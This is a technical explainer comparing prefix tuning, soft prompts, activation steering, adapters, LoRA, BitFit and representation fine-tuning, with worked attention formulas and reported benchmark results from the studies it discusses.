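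The extra numbers give more freedom. Any written prompt is also a soft prompt, made of the embeddings of its words. Any soft prompt placed first in a decoder-only model is also a prefix, made of the keys and values that the model would compute from it. But many soft prompts match no written prompt, and the same is true of prefixes and soft prompts. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) checked that a real model can use the extra freedom that soft prompts give over written ones. When they prompted an early Llama model with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single trained vector instead, they found 46,812, and their search was not exhaustive.

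In their main test, Li and Liang used GPT-2 Medium (345 million weights) to turn tables of restaurant data into sentences. The prefix had about 0.1% as many numbers as the model. It scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, compared with 68.2 for full fine-tuning and 66.3 for adapters of the same size. With only 50 to 500 training examples, the prefix beat full fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 points. It did less well at summarising news articles with another model, BART. There it scored 36.05 on a similar measure, compared with 37.25 for full fine-tuning, even though the prefix was larger, at about 2% of the model's size.

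Li and Liang also tried training only the input embeddings, which amounts to prompt tuning. On the restaurant tables this scored 48.1 with one vector and 62.2 with ten, and twenty did no better than ten. They concluded that the input layer alone was not expressive enough. Lester and colleagues' results suggest that this limitation was partly due to the small size of the models, although most of the tasks in their tests required a short label rather than a whole sentence.

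Position also mattered. When Li and Liang put the trained activations between the table and its description, the best score fell to 67.9. They think this is because the activations could then influence only the description, whereas a prefix also changes how the model processes the table.

### What a prefix does inside one attention head

Take a prefix with a single key $k_0$ and value $v_0$, and consider one head as it updates position $i$. Write $e_j = \exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$ for the exponential of each score and $Z$ for the sum of $e_j$ over the content, meaning the tokens of the request and the reply so far. Without the prefix, the head gives content token $j$ the weight $a_{ij} = e_j/Z$, and the weighted sum of values is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The prefix adds $e_0$ to the denominator, so the weights become

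$$A_i = \frac{e_0}{e_0 + Z} \;\text{ on the prefix}, \qquad \frac{e_j}{e_0 + Z} = (1 - A_i)\,a_{ij} \;\text{ on content token } j$$

and the new weighted sum is

$$o_i' = (1 - A_i)\,o_i + A_i v_0$$

In the earlier example, "open" attended to "library", "time" and "the" with scores of 3, 1 and 0, which gave weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A prefix with a score of 1.78 takes a weight of $A = 0.2$. The other weights fall to 0.68, 0.09 and 0.03. If the old sum was $(2, 0)$ and the prefix's value is $(0, 5)$, the new sum is

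$$0.8 \times (2, 0) + 0.2 \times (0, 5) = (1.6,\, 1)$$

"Library" still has 7.4 times the weight of "time". No choice of $k_0$ can change that ratio, because the prefix scales down every content weight by the same factor. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived the formula and noted that it resembles an adapter. Petrov and colleagues concluded from it that, at the layer where it acts, a prefix shifts the head's output but cannot change the relative attention weights of the content tokens. They confirmed this in the first layer of a Llama model.

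With several prefix vectors, $A_i$ is their total weight, and $v_0$ is an average of their values, weighted towards those with the best-matching keys. The direction of the shift can then differ from token to token, but Petrov and colleagues found that the weights within the prefix hardly changed from one input to another, so the direction hardly changed either. They suspect that each trained vector has to meet two conflicting requirements, since its key must attract attention while its value sets the direction. This conflict arises in their version of prefix tuning because it computes the key and value from the same vector, whereas Li and Liang train keys and values separately.

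The restriction applies only within each layer. The shifted outputs enter the residual stream, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from them, so from the second layer on, a prefix can change which content tokens attend to which. A steering vector's shift to the next layer's keys largely cancels in the softmax because it is the same at every position, but a prefix's shift does not, because $A_i$ differs across positions. Full fine-tuning can also change the matrices that compare one content token with another, which neither method can do.

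### What a prefix can make a frozen model do

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. The first had one layer and one head, and sorted ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning retrained it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a one-vector prefix for the same task gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

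A second model was trained on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Its input did not indicate which task to perform, so it performed one more or less at random. Adding a prefix trained for any one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

The third model, pretrained on the same four tasks, is the most informative because its 40 layers gave a prefix many chances to change attention indirectly. With a ten-vector prefix, it could sort the digits and then add one, a combination it had not been trained on, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix for counting how often each digit occurs reached only 1%, although a two-layer transformer can do this exactly. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can bring out and combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach new ones.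 It is less clear how far this limits a large language model, which has far more than four skills to combine. Writing in a formal register is surely one of them, so the library's soft prompt would only have to select it.

A few months later, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, which seems to contradict their earlier result. For functions from one sequence to another, the number of layers required grows in proportion to sequence length.

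The formula above helps explain how this is possible. If a long prefix takes nearly all the attention, $A_i$ is close to 1. The old output then almost disappears, and the head returns an average of the prefix's values, weighted towards those whose keys best match the query. If the keys are spread over the range of possible queries, and each key's value is the target function's value at that point, the head works like a lookup table that interpolates between its entries. Statisticians call this kernel regression. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) constructs soft prompts that make a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights perform this kind of regression.

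In such a construction, the prefix stores all the knowledge, and the frozen model only retrieves it. The theorem guarantees only that suitable frozen weights exist, so it does not contradict the failed sorting experiment, which started from weights trained for another purpose. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) has results of both kinds. It proves that for a one-layer transformer with given weights, there are datasets that no soft prompt can fit, because two examples share a token but require unrelated outputs for it.

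Prompt tuning may also need a very long prompt. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that prompt tuning can be universal even on a transformer with one layer and one attention head, but that the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to memorise a dataset can grow exponentially with the precision required.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) pretrained a network to predict the tosses of coins whose biases were uniformly random, then tried to adapt it to coins with only two possible biases. A prompt of ordinary tosses can narrow the network's estimate around one bias, but not around two separate ones. Soft prompts consistently improved the predictions but did not overcome this limit. Changing the weights gave more flexibility.

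### Competing for attention

The one-head formula also shows how a prefix differs from a vector that an operator adds. Rewritten as an addition, the effect of the prefix is

$$o_i' = o_i + A_i\,(v_0 - o_i)$$

In the worked example, this adds $(-0.4,\, 1)$. The second entry is the intended change, and the first is the part of the old output that the prefix displaced. Adding the vector $(0, 1)$ instead would make the same intended change and leave the first entry at 2.

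The push from a prefix also depends on how much attention the prefix receives. If the context grows to ten times as many tokens with the same mix of scores, the prefix's score is still 1.78, but its weight falls from 0.2 to 0.024, and the push shrinks in proportion. An added vector stays the same size however long the context gets.

One advantage of competition is that $A_i$ depends on the query, so the trained vectors can affect inputs differently even though they are constant. For example, if tokens in customers' requests produced queries that matched the prefix's key and tokens in colleagues' requests did not, the prefix would make the model formal with customers and barely affect its replies to colleagues. A steering vector adds the same vector to the activations for both groups, so any difference in its effect has to come from the later layers.

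Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, attribute prefix tuning's poor performance on recent models to this competition. They think a long prefix outweighs the request, and a short one loses its influence when the request is long. They reject the idea that fixed attention patterns limit the method, because they found that prefixes in deep models change attention patterns considerably and still perform badly.

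Their remedy (called Prefix-Tuning+ in an earlier version) takes the prefix out of the softmax. They first split the head's output into a content part and a prefix part, so that the two no longer share a denominator. Then they replace the prefix part, which was an average over keys and values, with a trained matrix $M$ multiplied by a simple fixed function $\phi$ of the query:

$$o_i' = o_i + \phi(q_i)^\top M$$

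The old output keeps its full size, and the added term no longer shrinks as the context grows. Because $\phi(q_i)$ varies with the query, the method is closer to an adapter running alongside attention than to steering. If $\phi(q_i)$ were the same for every token, the added term would be a fixed vector, and the method would amount to steering the head's output.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three text-classification benchmarks with two chat models, of 3 and 7 billion weights, using one training example per class. Averaged over the six combinations, accuracy was 70% for the new method, 62% for LoRA, 61% for full fine-tuning and 41% for ordinary prefix tuning. Prefix tuning's low score is surprising because Li and Liang's prefixes had done best with small training sets. It shows that prefixes don't reliably match full fine-tuning on newer models of moderate size, though it doesn't contradict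 Lester and colleagues' finding, which concerned an 11-billion-weight model and full datasets.

In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 critiques of mathematical solutions scored 62.5% on one problem set with the new method and 23.9% with LoRA. That margin may not be typical, because the new method scored 25.7% with 10,000 critiques, and neither of the two other problem sets showed a comparable jump.

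These results are better evidence that the new design works than that competition for attention was the problem. Wang and colleagues removed that competition, but they also replaced a short list of keys and values with a full trained matrix, which can produce a wider variety of shifts. Either change could account for the improvement.

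## When an added vector can reproduce the effect of a prompt

Zhu and Zhu's theorem gives a condition under which adding a prompt token and steering an existing token have exactly the same effect on an attention head. In their setting, a request ends with a token at position $n$. A user can append one more token $p$, such as the word "formally", or an operator can leave the text alone and add a vector $r$ to the last token's activation, $h_n$. If the condition holds, the head's output for a later token that attends to the request is the same in both cases.

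### Standing in for one extra token

As in the formula for prefixes, $e_j$ is the exponential of the later token's attention score for token $j$. With the prompt token present, the last token and the prompt token together add $e_n v_n + e_p v_p$ to the head's weighted sum of values and $e_n + e_p$ to the total weight that divides it. The two tokens affect the head's output only through these two quantities. A single token would therefore have the same effect if it had weight $e_n + e_p$ and its value were the average of $v_n$ and $v_p$, weighted by $e_n$ and $e_p$.

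Suppose the last token has weight 2 and value $(3, 0)$, and "formally" has weight 1 and value $(0, 3)$. Together they have weight 3 and weighted average value $(2, 1)$. If the other tokens have a total weight of 7 and values of zero, the head's output is $3 \times (2, 1)/10 = (0.6,\, 0.3)$. To match this without "formally", steering must move the last token's value from $(3, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ and multiply its weight by 1.5.

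Zhu and Zhu give a vector that does both:

$$r = \frac{e_p}{e_n + e_p}\,(h_p - h_n) + c z$$

The first term produces the right value by moving the last token's activation part of the way towards the prompt token's (a third of the way in the example). The second term corrects the weight, using a direction $z$ that the value matrix maps to zero ($W_V z = 0$) but that changes the attention score ($q^\top W_K z \neq 0$, where $q$ is the later token's query). The number $c$ is chosen to give the right weight. By the theorem, some $r$ gives an exact match whenever such a $z$ exists. This condition is mild. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, a head's value matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 128, so it maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero.

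The construction depends on adding the vector at only some token positions, because the shift in the keys largely cancels when every position receives the same vector.

Even so, $r$ differs from a usual steering vector because its formula contains $h_n$, $h_p$ and $q$, so a different request generally needs a different $r$. The theorem also covers only one head in one layer, ignores normalisation and positional encoding, and holds the activations of all other tokens fixed. A real layer has many heads, and the same $r$ has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each head has its own exact match but no single $r$ matches both. Matching gets harder across layers, because a change in one layer alters the queries, keys and values of the next. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent over a whole model.

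### Other queries and longer prompts

A prompt has to influence many later tokens, each with its own query. Suppose the next token in the example attends equally to the last token and to "formally", with a weight of 2 for each. The pair now has weight 4 and average value $(1.5, 1.5)$, so the prompted output is about $(0.55,\, 0.55)$. If the steered token still has the value $(2, 1)$ and steering still multiplies its weight by 1.5, the steered output stays at $(0.6,\, 0.3)$. The outputs no longer match because the steered token holds a fixed blend of the two values, while attention to the real pair blends them differently for each query.

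A change to the query leaves the blend correct if it is perpendicular to the difference between the two tokens' keys. If it is also perpendicular to $W_K r$, the weight stays correct too. In a head whose queries have 128 dimensions, this leaves at least 126 dimensions in which the query can change without causing error. For other changes, Zhu and Zhu prove that the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries that cause no error.

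Longer prompts leave less freedom, because each token has its own key and the relative weights of all the tokens must now stay fixed. With $m$ prompt tokens and $k$ steered tokens, a query may have to satisfy as many as $m + k$ conditions, so replacing a 20-token instruction by steering one token could use up 21 of the 128 dimensions. Steering more tokens with the same $r$ does not help, because each one can add another condition.

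Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They used the model's real attention computation, including normalisation and positions. The error was very small for harmless queries and grew as queries got further from them. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.

### Steering only the start of an answer

An operator who writes a prompt does not have to intervene again while the model answers. This led Zhu and Zhu to ask whether steering could also stop early. Their method, Prefix Steering (unrelated to prefix tuning), adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the first few generated ones.

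The experiments tested steering on four models, two from the Qwen3 family and two from OLMo 3, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights. Three of the five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, to write positively and to write politely. The other two were to solve a mathematics problem and give the answer either in a box or in plain text. For these formatting tasks, the vector was the average effect of the format instruction on the activation at the last prompt token, calculated as the mean activation with the instruction minus the mean without it. The measure of any loss of ability from steering was accuracy on the mathematics problems or, for the first three tasks, on MMLU-Pro, a general multiple-choice test.

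Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and usually preserved more of the model's ability. Steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one, but generally reduced ability more. Steering the whole answer gave the strongest control in some cases. On the 7-billion-weight model, none of the schedules that gradually reduced the steering strength or adjusted it to the text consistently did better on both control and ability.

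The comparison may somewhat understate how well steering every token works, because Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for ordinary addition, each ten times the one before. If one strength was too weak for a whole answer and the next did damage, a strength in between might have worked better. Steering only a few tokens allows a greater strength, and their analysis of a single head suggests how much greater. If the first of two steered tokens receives a quarter of their combined attention, steering it alone at four times the strength has about the same effect as steering both.

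Text prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu think the plain-text prompt was less effective because the models already tend to put mathematical answers in a box. But the prompts were short. The whole prompt for politeness was "Respond politely and respectfully." More careful prompts might have narrowed steering's lead on safety and plain-text answers.

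It is unclear whether one steered token affects a whole answer mainly through its cached keys and values or through the first words it leads the model to write. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, the steered model began with "Sorry" and then refused a request for drug synthesis instructions, as it might have done after that word without any steering. The first words are a harder way to explain the formatting results, because the format appears only at the end of a long solution. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

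These results also do not confirm the theorem, because the vectors were not the ones it constructs. Zhu and Zhu compared the two kinds of vector for safety and found positive cosine similarities, which they call high correlation in one passage and partial alignment in another.

### What a prompt does to each token

The effect of a prompt can also be measured directly. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, first had a model answer a question with an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be sycophantic. They then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction, and subtracted the activations at each token $i$ of the answer:

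$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with instruction}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

The length of $\Delta_i$ varied greatly between tokens, whereas a steering vector at that layer would make $\Delta_i$ equal to $\alpha v$ at every token. The length was close to zero at some tokens and largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards flattery or away from it. This variation is unsurprising given the one-head formula for prefixes, in which the size of the change a prefix makes depends on each token's query.

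This fits with the success of steering a single token, which affects later tokens through attention, so the effect can vary from token to token as a prompt's does. Steering every token changes all their activations by the same amount, including those a prompt would barely affect.

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a simpler substitute for the prompt, which they call a Prompt Steering Replacement model. It keeps a single direction $v$ but calculates the strength for each token from that token's activation:

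$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w^\top h_i + b)\,v$$

The model adds $\alpha \max(0, w^\top h_i + b)\,v$ to the activation $h_i$ at each token, where $\max(0, x)$ is the ReLU function and the vector $w$ and number $b$ are trained along with $v$. If $w^\top h_i + b$ is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, the model adds $3\alpha v$ to the first and nothing to the second. Because the edit depends on the input, this is no longer steering with a fixed vector. It can imitate a prompt only if the prompt's effect lies along one direction and the unsteered activation contains enough information to determine the effect's strength. The edit can be made at one layer or, with separate parameters, at every layer.

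The training data are answers that the model wrote with the instruction present. In the main tests, Heyman and Vandeputte discarded most answers that failed to show the trait or were incoherent, so the substitute learned mainly from cases where prompting had worked. They compared two losses. One is the squared difference between the edited and prompted activations, summed over the edited layer and all later layers. The other is the language-modelling loss on the prompted answers, which lets the activations differ as long as the answers become probable.

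They tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) on three chat models. Because stronger steering tends to make text less coherent, they adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait scores out of 100, rated by another language model. All its trained methods use the squared-difference loss.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
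|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained steering vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Replacement model, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained steering vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement model, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Text prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Adjusting the strength for each token clearly helped at a single layer, but every single-layer method did worse than prompting. Steering all the layers helped much more. Fixed vectors at every layer beat prompting on two of the three models, and the replacement model beat it on all three, though by only one point on two of them. Matching a prompt's effect on these traits therefore doesn't require adjusting the strength for each token.

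Adding a single constant vector moved the activations at that layer further from the prompted activations than they were without steering. In later layers, the steered activations moved closer again, and the vector's effect began to vary from token to token, as a prompt's does. This suggests that the frozen layers redistributed part of the vector's effect across tokens.

The all-layer replacement model came even closer. In the sycophancy test on the smallest model, the replacement model's activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to the prompted ones than those produced by a differently worded instruction for the same trait. This is partly to be expected, because the replacement model learned from five instructions at once, and an average of five effects tends to be closer to each effect than the effects are to one another.

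Formatting instructions, such as writing without commas or adding a title, were harder to reproduce. Across four models, prompting produced the required format in 62% to 86% of cases. A trained constant vector at one layer did so in 11% to 19%, little better than no steering for three of the models. The replacement model reached 55% to 66% at one layer and 61% to 72% at all layers. Both were trained with the language-modelling loss, which usually worked better here. For several instructions, training barely reduced the squared difference, which suggests that a single direction could not reproduce the prompt's effect.

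This test put steering at a disadvantage in two ways. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the strength of these methods at 1 instead of tuning it. Five of the twelve instruction types also included a detail, such as the number of sections, that could be given in the prompt but not to the trained edit. Without those five types, the all-layer replacement model beat prompting on three of the four models.

Combining the instruction in the prompt with the one-layer replacement model worked better than using either alone. Success rose to between 83% and 93%, while coherence fell by up to 6 points. The all-layer version also scored higher than prompting on AxBench, a benchmark of hundreds of concepts.

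### Prompts and vectors as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account of why the two methods combine. They treat a behaviour as the expression of a hidden concept, such as a persona, to which the model assigns some probability $p$. In Bayesian terms, examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior probability, the one it has before any evidence. Evidence and prior add up when probabilities are written as log-odds:

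$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{\kappa}$$

Here $b$ is the starting point without steering or examples, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering strength, and $N$ is the number of examples. The exponent $\kappa$ is below 1, so each additional example has less effect than the one before.

Suppose $b = -4$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. Without steering, the probability reaches one half with 16 examples. At a steering strength of 1 it takes 4 examples, and at a strength of 2 it takes none. With 4 examples in the prompt, strengths of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. Near a probability of one half, a small change in either the strength or the number of examples can therefore have a large effect on behaviour.

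The main experiments used five personas that chat models normally avoid, including narcissism and moral nihilism. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers in character, then asked it whether it would make a given statement. They also steered it with difference-in-means vectors at a range of strengths. They fitted the four constants for each persona, and the formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take to reach the crossing point, with a correlation of 0.97.

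This is good evidence that steering and examples can substitute for each other for a single yes-or-no behaviour, but it doesn't show that they do the same thing inside the model. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, which can hide individual inputs on which a vector has no effect or the opposite effect. The formula also held only within a limited range of strengths, and steering usually worked at only one or a few layers. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The prompts were lists of examples, so we don't know whether a written instruction would also behave like a fixed amount of evidence.

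### Reading a vector back from an input

If a prompt's effect can be written as a difference of activations, that difference can be used for steering. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* tests this, though most of the paper goes in the opposite direction, from a vector to an input. It starts with a difference-in-means vector for answering in German. Adding this vector at four layers of Gemma 2 2B, to the chat-template tokens between the request and the answer, produced German answers to 90% of 30 English requests.

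For each request, an algorithm then searched for 20 ordinary tokens to append. It replaced one token at a time to bring the activations at the same template tokens as close as possible to the steered ones. These suffixes were mostly unreadable, but they produced German answers to 87% of the requests without any direct edit to the model's activations.

The last step was to compute a new vector for each request by subtracting the activations without the suffix from those with it. The average of these 30 vectors, added at a strength of 2, produced German answers 80% of the time. Steering each request with the vector from its own suffix worked only 63% of the time. The average probably did better because every suffix also has accidental effects, which averaging removes. But it was tested on the requests it came from, so its success on new ones is unknown.

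The same work also tested a soft prompt, replacing the 20 ordinary tokens with 20 free vectors trained at the input to match the same steered activations. With the target set at a strength of 1, this raised the share of German answers from 53% to 97% in Gemma and from 80% to 93% in a small Qwen3 model. At a strength of 2, the soft prompt's share dropped to 70% in the Qwen3 model, which often returned nothing. Replacing each trained vector with the nearest real token gave no German answers. These vectors were trained to match activations, whereas an ordinary soft prompt is trained to make chosen answers probable. The results therefore show that vectors at the input can imitate steering, but not that a steering vector can replace a soft prompt trained for a task.

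Zhu and Zhu's theorem also applies to soft prompts. The proof doesn't require $h_p$ to come from a real word, so within one head a steered token can reproduce the effect of a soft-prompt vector, just as it can for a written token. The same reasoning applies to a trained prefix if some activation would produce the prefix's value, because only the prefix's value and attention weight matter. But soft prompts usually come before the request, so they can change the activations of every token in it from the first layer onwards. This makes the theorem's assumption that those activations stay fixed less realistic than it is for a token appended at the end.

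The experimental findings transfer less readily to soft prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte's subtraction would work equally well for a soft prompt, but they applied it only to written instructions, and a soft prompt might spread its effect differently over the tokens. Bigelow and colleagues' formula depends on the number of examples, and a soft prompt contains no examples. Prefix Steering was also compared only with written prompts.

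## Adapters, low-rank weight updates and trained edits of activations

A steering vector adds the same numbers to every activation it is applied to. An adapter or a LoRA module computes what to add from its input activation, so the change can differ between tokens.

### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, designed the bottleneck adapter for BERT, a Google model that developers mostly used to classify text. The input to the adapter is the output $u$ of an attention or MLP sublayer, before the model adds it to the residual stream. A matrix $W_1$ reduces the $d$ numbers in $u$ to $m$, perhaps from 4,096 to 64. A non-linear function $\phi$ acts on each of the $m$ numbers, and a second matrix $W_2$ expands them to $d$ again. The adapter adds the result to $u$:

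$$u \leftarrow u + W_2\,\phi(W_1 u)$$

Each matrix also has a bias, which the formula leaves out. Every layer gets two adapters, one after attention and one after the MLP. Training starts with $W_1$ and $W_2$ close to zero, so the adapter at first returns $u$ almost unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the starting values were too large.

On GLUE, a benchmark of English language-understanding tasks, BERT scored 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning, although the adapter method trained only 3.6% as many numbers per task. Houlsby and colleagues picked the best of three adapter sizes for each task; with $m$ fixed at 64, the score was 79.6. On 17 other classification tasks, average accuracy was 73.3% with adapters and 73.7% with full fine-tuning. Alongside the adapters, the researchers retrained the model's normalisation factors and a final classification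 layer for each task, which contributed to these results. Training the normalisation factors without adapters did not work well.

### LoRA

An adapter is an extra step that the model must finish before it can go on, which slows it down. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided this by changing the weight matrices themselves. Where the original model multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, LoRA computes

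$$W_0 x + BAx$$

The matrix $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them to the length of the output. $r$ is called the rank and is commonly 8. The added term looks like a bottleneck adapter without the non-linear function, except that it runs beside an existing matrix and takes the same input.

Before training, $B$ is zero and $A$ is random, so the model starts unchanged. The two matrices cannot both start at zero, because then neither would ever change. If $g$ is the gradient at the output, the gradient for $B$ is $g(Ax)^\top$, which is zero when $A$ is zero, and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top g\,x^\top$, which is zero when $B$ is zero.

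Since $W_0x + BAx = (W_0 + BA)x$, a developer can compute $W_0 + BA$ once and store it in place of $W_0$, so the model needs no more computation than before. Subtracting $BA$ restores $W_0$, and then adding a different product switches the model to another task. A bottleneck adapter can't be merged this way because it applies the function $\phi$ between its two matrices, so no single matrix can replace all three steps.

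In most of their experiments, Hu and colleagues changed only the query and value matrices of attention. Changing the query matrix alters token $i$'s attention score for token $j$ in proportion to $(BAx_i)^\top k_j$, which differs from one key to the next. LoRA can therefore change the ratio in the earlier example, where "open" gave "library" 7.4 times as much attention as "time", which no prefix in the same layer could do.

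The largest test used GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. LoRA turned questions into database queries with 73.4% accuracy using 4.7 million trained weights and 74.0% using 37.7 million, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. Results on this task vary by about half a point between runs, so these scores are effectively tied. LoRA was 91.7% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 89.5% for full fine-tuning.

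A very low rank was often enough. Changing both the query and value matrices gave 73.4% accuracy on the database task at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Changing the query matrix alone gave 68.8% at rank 1 and never more than 70.5%, so the choice of matrices mattered more than the rank. However, Hu and colleagues thought a task in a language absent from the original training might need a much higher rank.

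Even if a rank-1 update works, cutting a larger update down to rank 1 afterwards can lose much of its benefit. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tried this on two image-generation models, and the rank-1 parts of their LoRAs kept only 43% and 63% of the gain.

### The same vector or a computed one

Rank 1 is also where LoRA comes closest to steering. $B$ is then a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a^\top$, so the output becomes

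$$(W_0 + ba^\top)x = W_0x + (a^\top x)\,b$$

If $a = (1, 0)$, then $a^\top x$ is the first entry of the input $x$, and the update shifts the output by that entry times $b$. The shift is $b$ for the input $(1, 2)$, $3b$ for $(3, 0)$ and zero for $(0, 5)$. A constant vector shifts all three outputs by the same amount, so one that matches the update for one of these inputs will be wrong for the other two.

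Suppose the first entry is 1 in requests from the library's customers and 0 in requests from colleagues, and $b$ points towards formality. The update would then make the assistant formal with customers without changing its replies to colleagues.

LoRA's added term has no constant part, so it can add the same vector to every input only if $a^\top x$ is the same for all of them. Trained LoRA modules may come close to adding a constant vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that a trained LoRA layer added to 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and found that they nearly always lay along a single line.

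A bottleneck adapter can do both. If $W_1$ is zero, the adapter's output depends only on its biases and is the same for every input. The non-linear function can also turn an adapter off for some inputs. For the input $(-3, 0)$, the rank-one update adds $-3b$, which moves the output in the wrong direction, while an adapter that computes $\max(0, a^\top x)\,b$ adds nothing.

This extra freedom seems to matter little. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared modules of this kind trained with and without the non-linear function. The two versions did about equally well on a test of common-sense reasoning in Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion weights. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, its answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 11.3% of the time with the function and 11.0% without it (the standard error was about half a percentage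 point).

### Training only the biases

Biases are the only weights in a model that already work like steering vectors, since they add the same numbers whatever the input. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trained only BERT's biases, which are less than 0.1% of its weights, and a new classification layer for each task. With this method, the larger BERT model averaged 84.2 on GLUE's validation data, compared with 84.1 for full fine-tuning.

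The choice of weights mattered. The smaller BERT model scored 82.4 when its biases were trained and 78.5 when the same number of randomly chosen weights were trained. On a question-answering task, training the biases beat full fine-tuning when the training set was small but did worse when it was large.

Training left BERT's key biases unchanged, as expected, because adding the same vector to every key does not change the softmax output. The query biases and the biases in the MLP's widening layer changed the most. Training only these two kinds gave a score of 81.1 in the smaller model.

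Most of these biases sit inside a layer, where a later step still acts on the change, so training them differs from training a steering vector. The exception is the bias of the LayerNorm at the end of each BERT layer, because no later step in the layer acts on it.

Few recent models could use BitFit. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used 18 models from seven families. Thirteen had no biases, and the other five had biases only for queries, keys and values.

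### Representation fine-tuning

LoRA needs a weight matrix to change, and the residual stream has none, because it only carries a sum from one layer to the next. *ReFT* (2024) introduced representation fine-tuning, which edits the stream directly. Its main version is called LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT) and replaces an activation $h$ by

$$h + R^\top(Wh + c - Rh)$$

The $r$ rows of the matrix $R$ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, and $Rh$ gives the position of $h$ along each of them. $Wh + c$ gives the positions that $h$ should have instead, where $W$ is a matrix of the same shape as $R$ and $c$ is a vector of $r$ numbers (the paper writes $b$ for $c$). $R^\top$ turns the difference, $Wh + c - Rh$, back into a vector of $d$ numbers. Training finds $R$, $W$ and $c$ together.

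After the edit, the activation's coordinates along the chosen directions are exactly $Wh + c$. Multiplying the whole expression by $R$ shows this, because $RR^\top$ is the identity and the two $Rh$ terms cancel. The activation does not change in any direction perpendicular to the rows of $R$.

Suppose an activation has two entries and the second measures formality, so that $R = (0, 1)$. Let $c = 3$. The result depends on what training chooses for $W$:

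| $W$ | Effect on formality | $(1, 2)$ becomes | $(3, 0)$ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$, the same as $R$ | raised by 3 | $(1, 5)$ | $(3, 3)$ |
| $(0, 0)$ | set to 3 | $(1, 3)$ | $(3, 3)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | set to 3 plus the first entry | $(1, 4)$ | $(3, 6)$ |

With $W = R$, the formula reduces to $h + R^\top c$, which is a steering vector. With $W = 0$, the edit sets every activation to the same level of formality, whatever its level was before. In the last row, the level depends on the rest of the activation, so it could differ between customers and colleagues.

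The formula comes from experiments on how models represent concepts. A researcher runs a model on two inputs and replaces part of one activation, its position along the rows of $R$, with the corresponding part of the other. If the output changes as expected, that part of the activation carries the concept. LoReFT also replaces this part, but it has no second input to copy from, so it learns to compute the new values with $Wh + c$.

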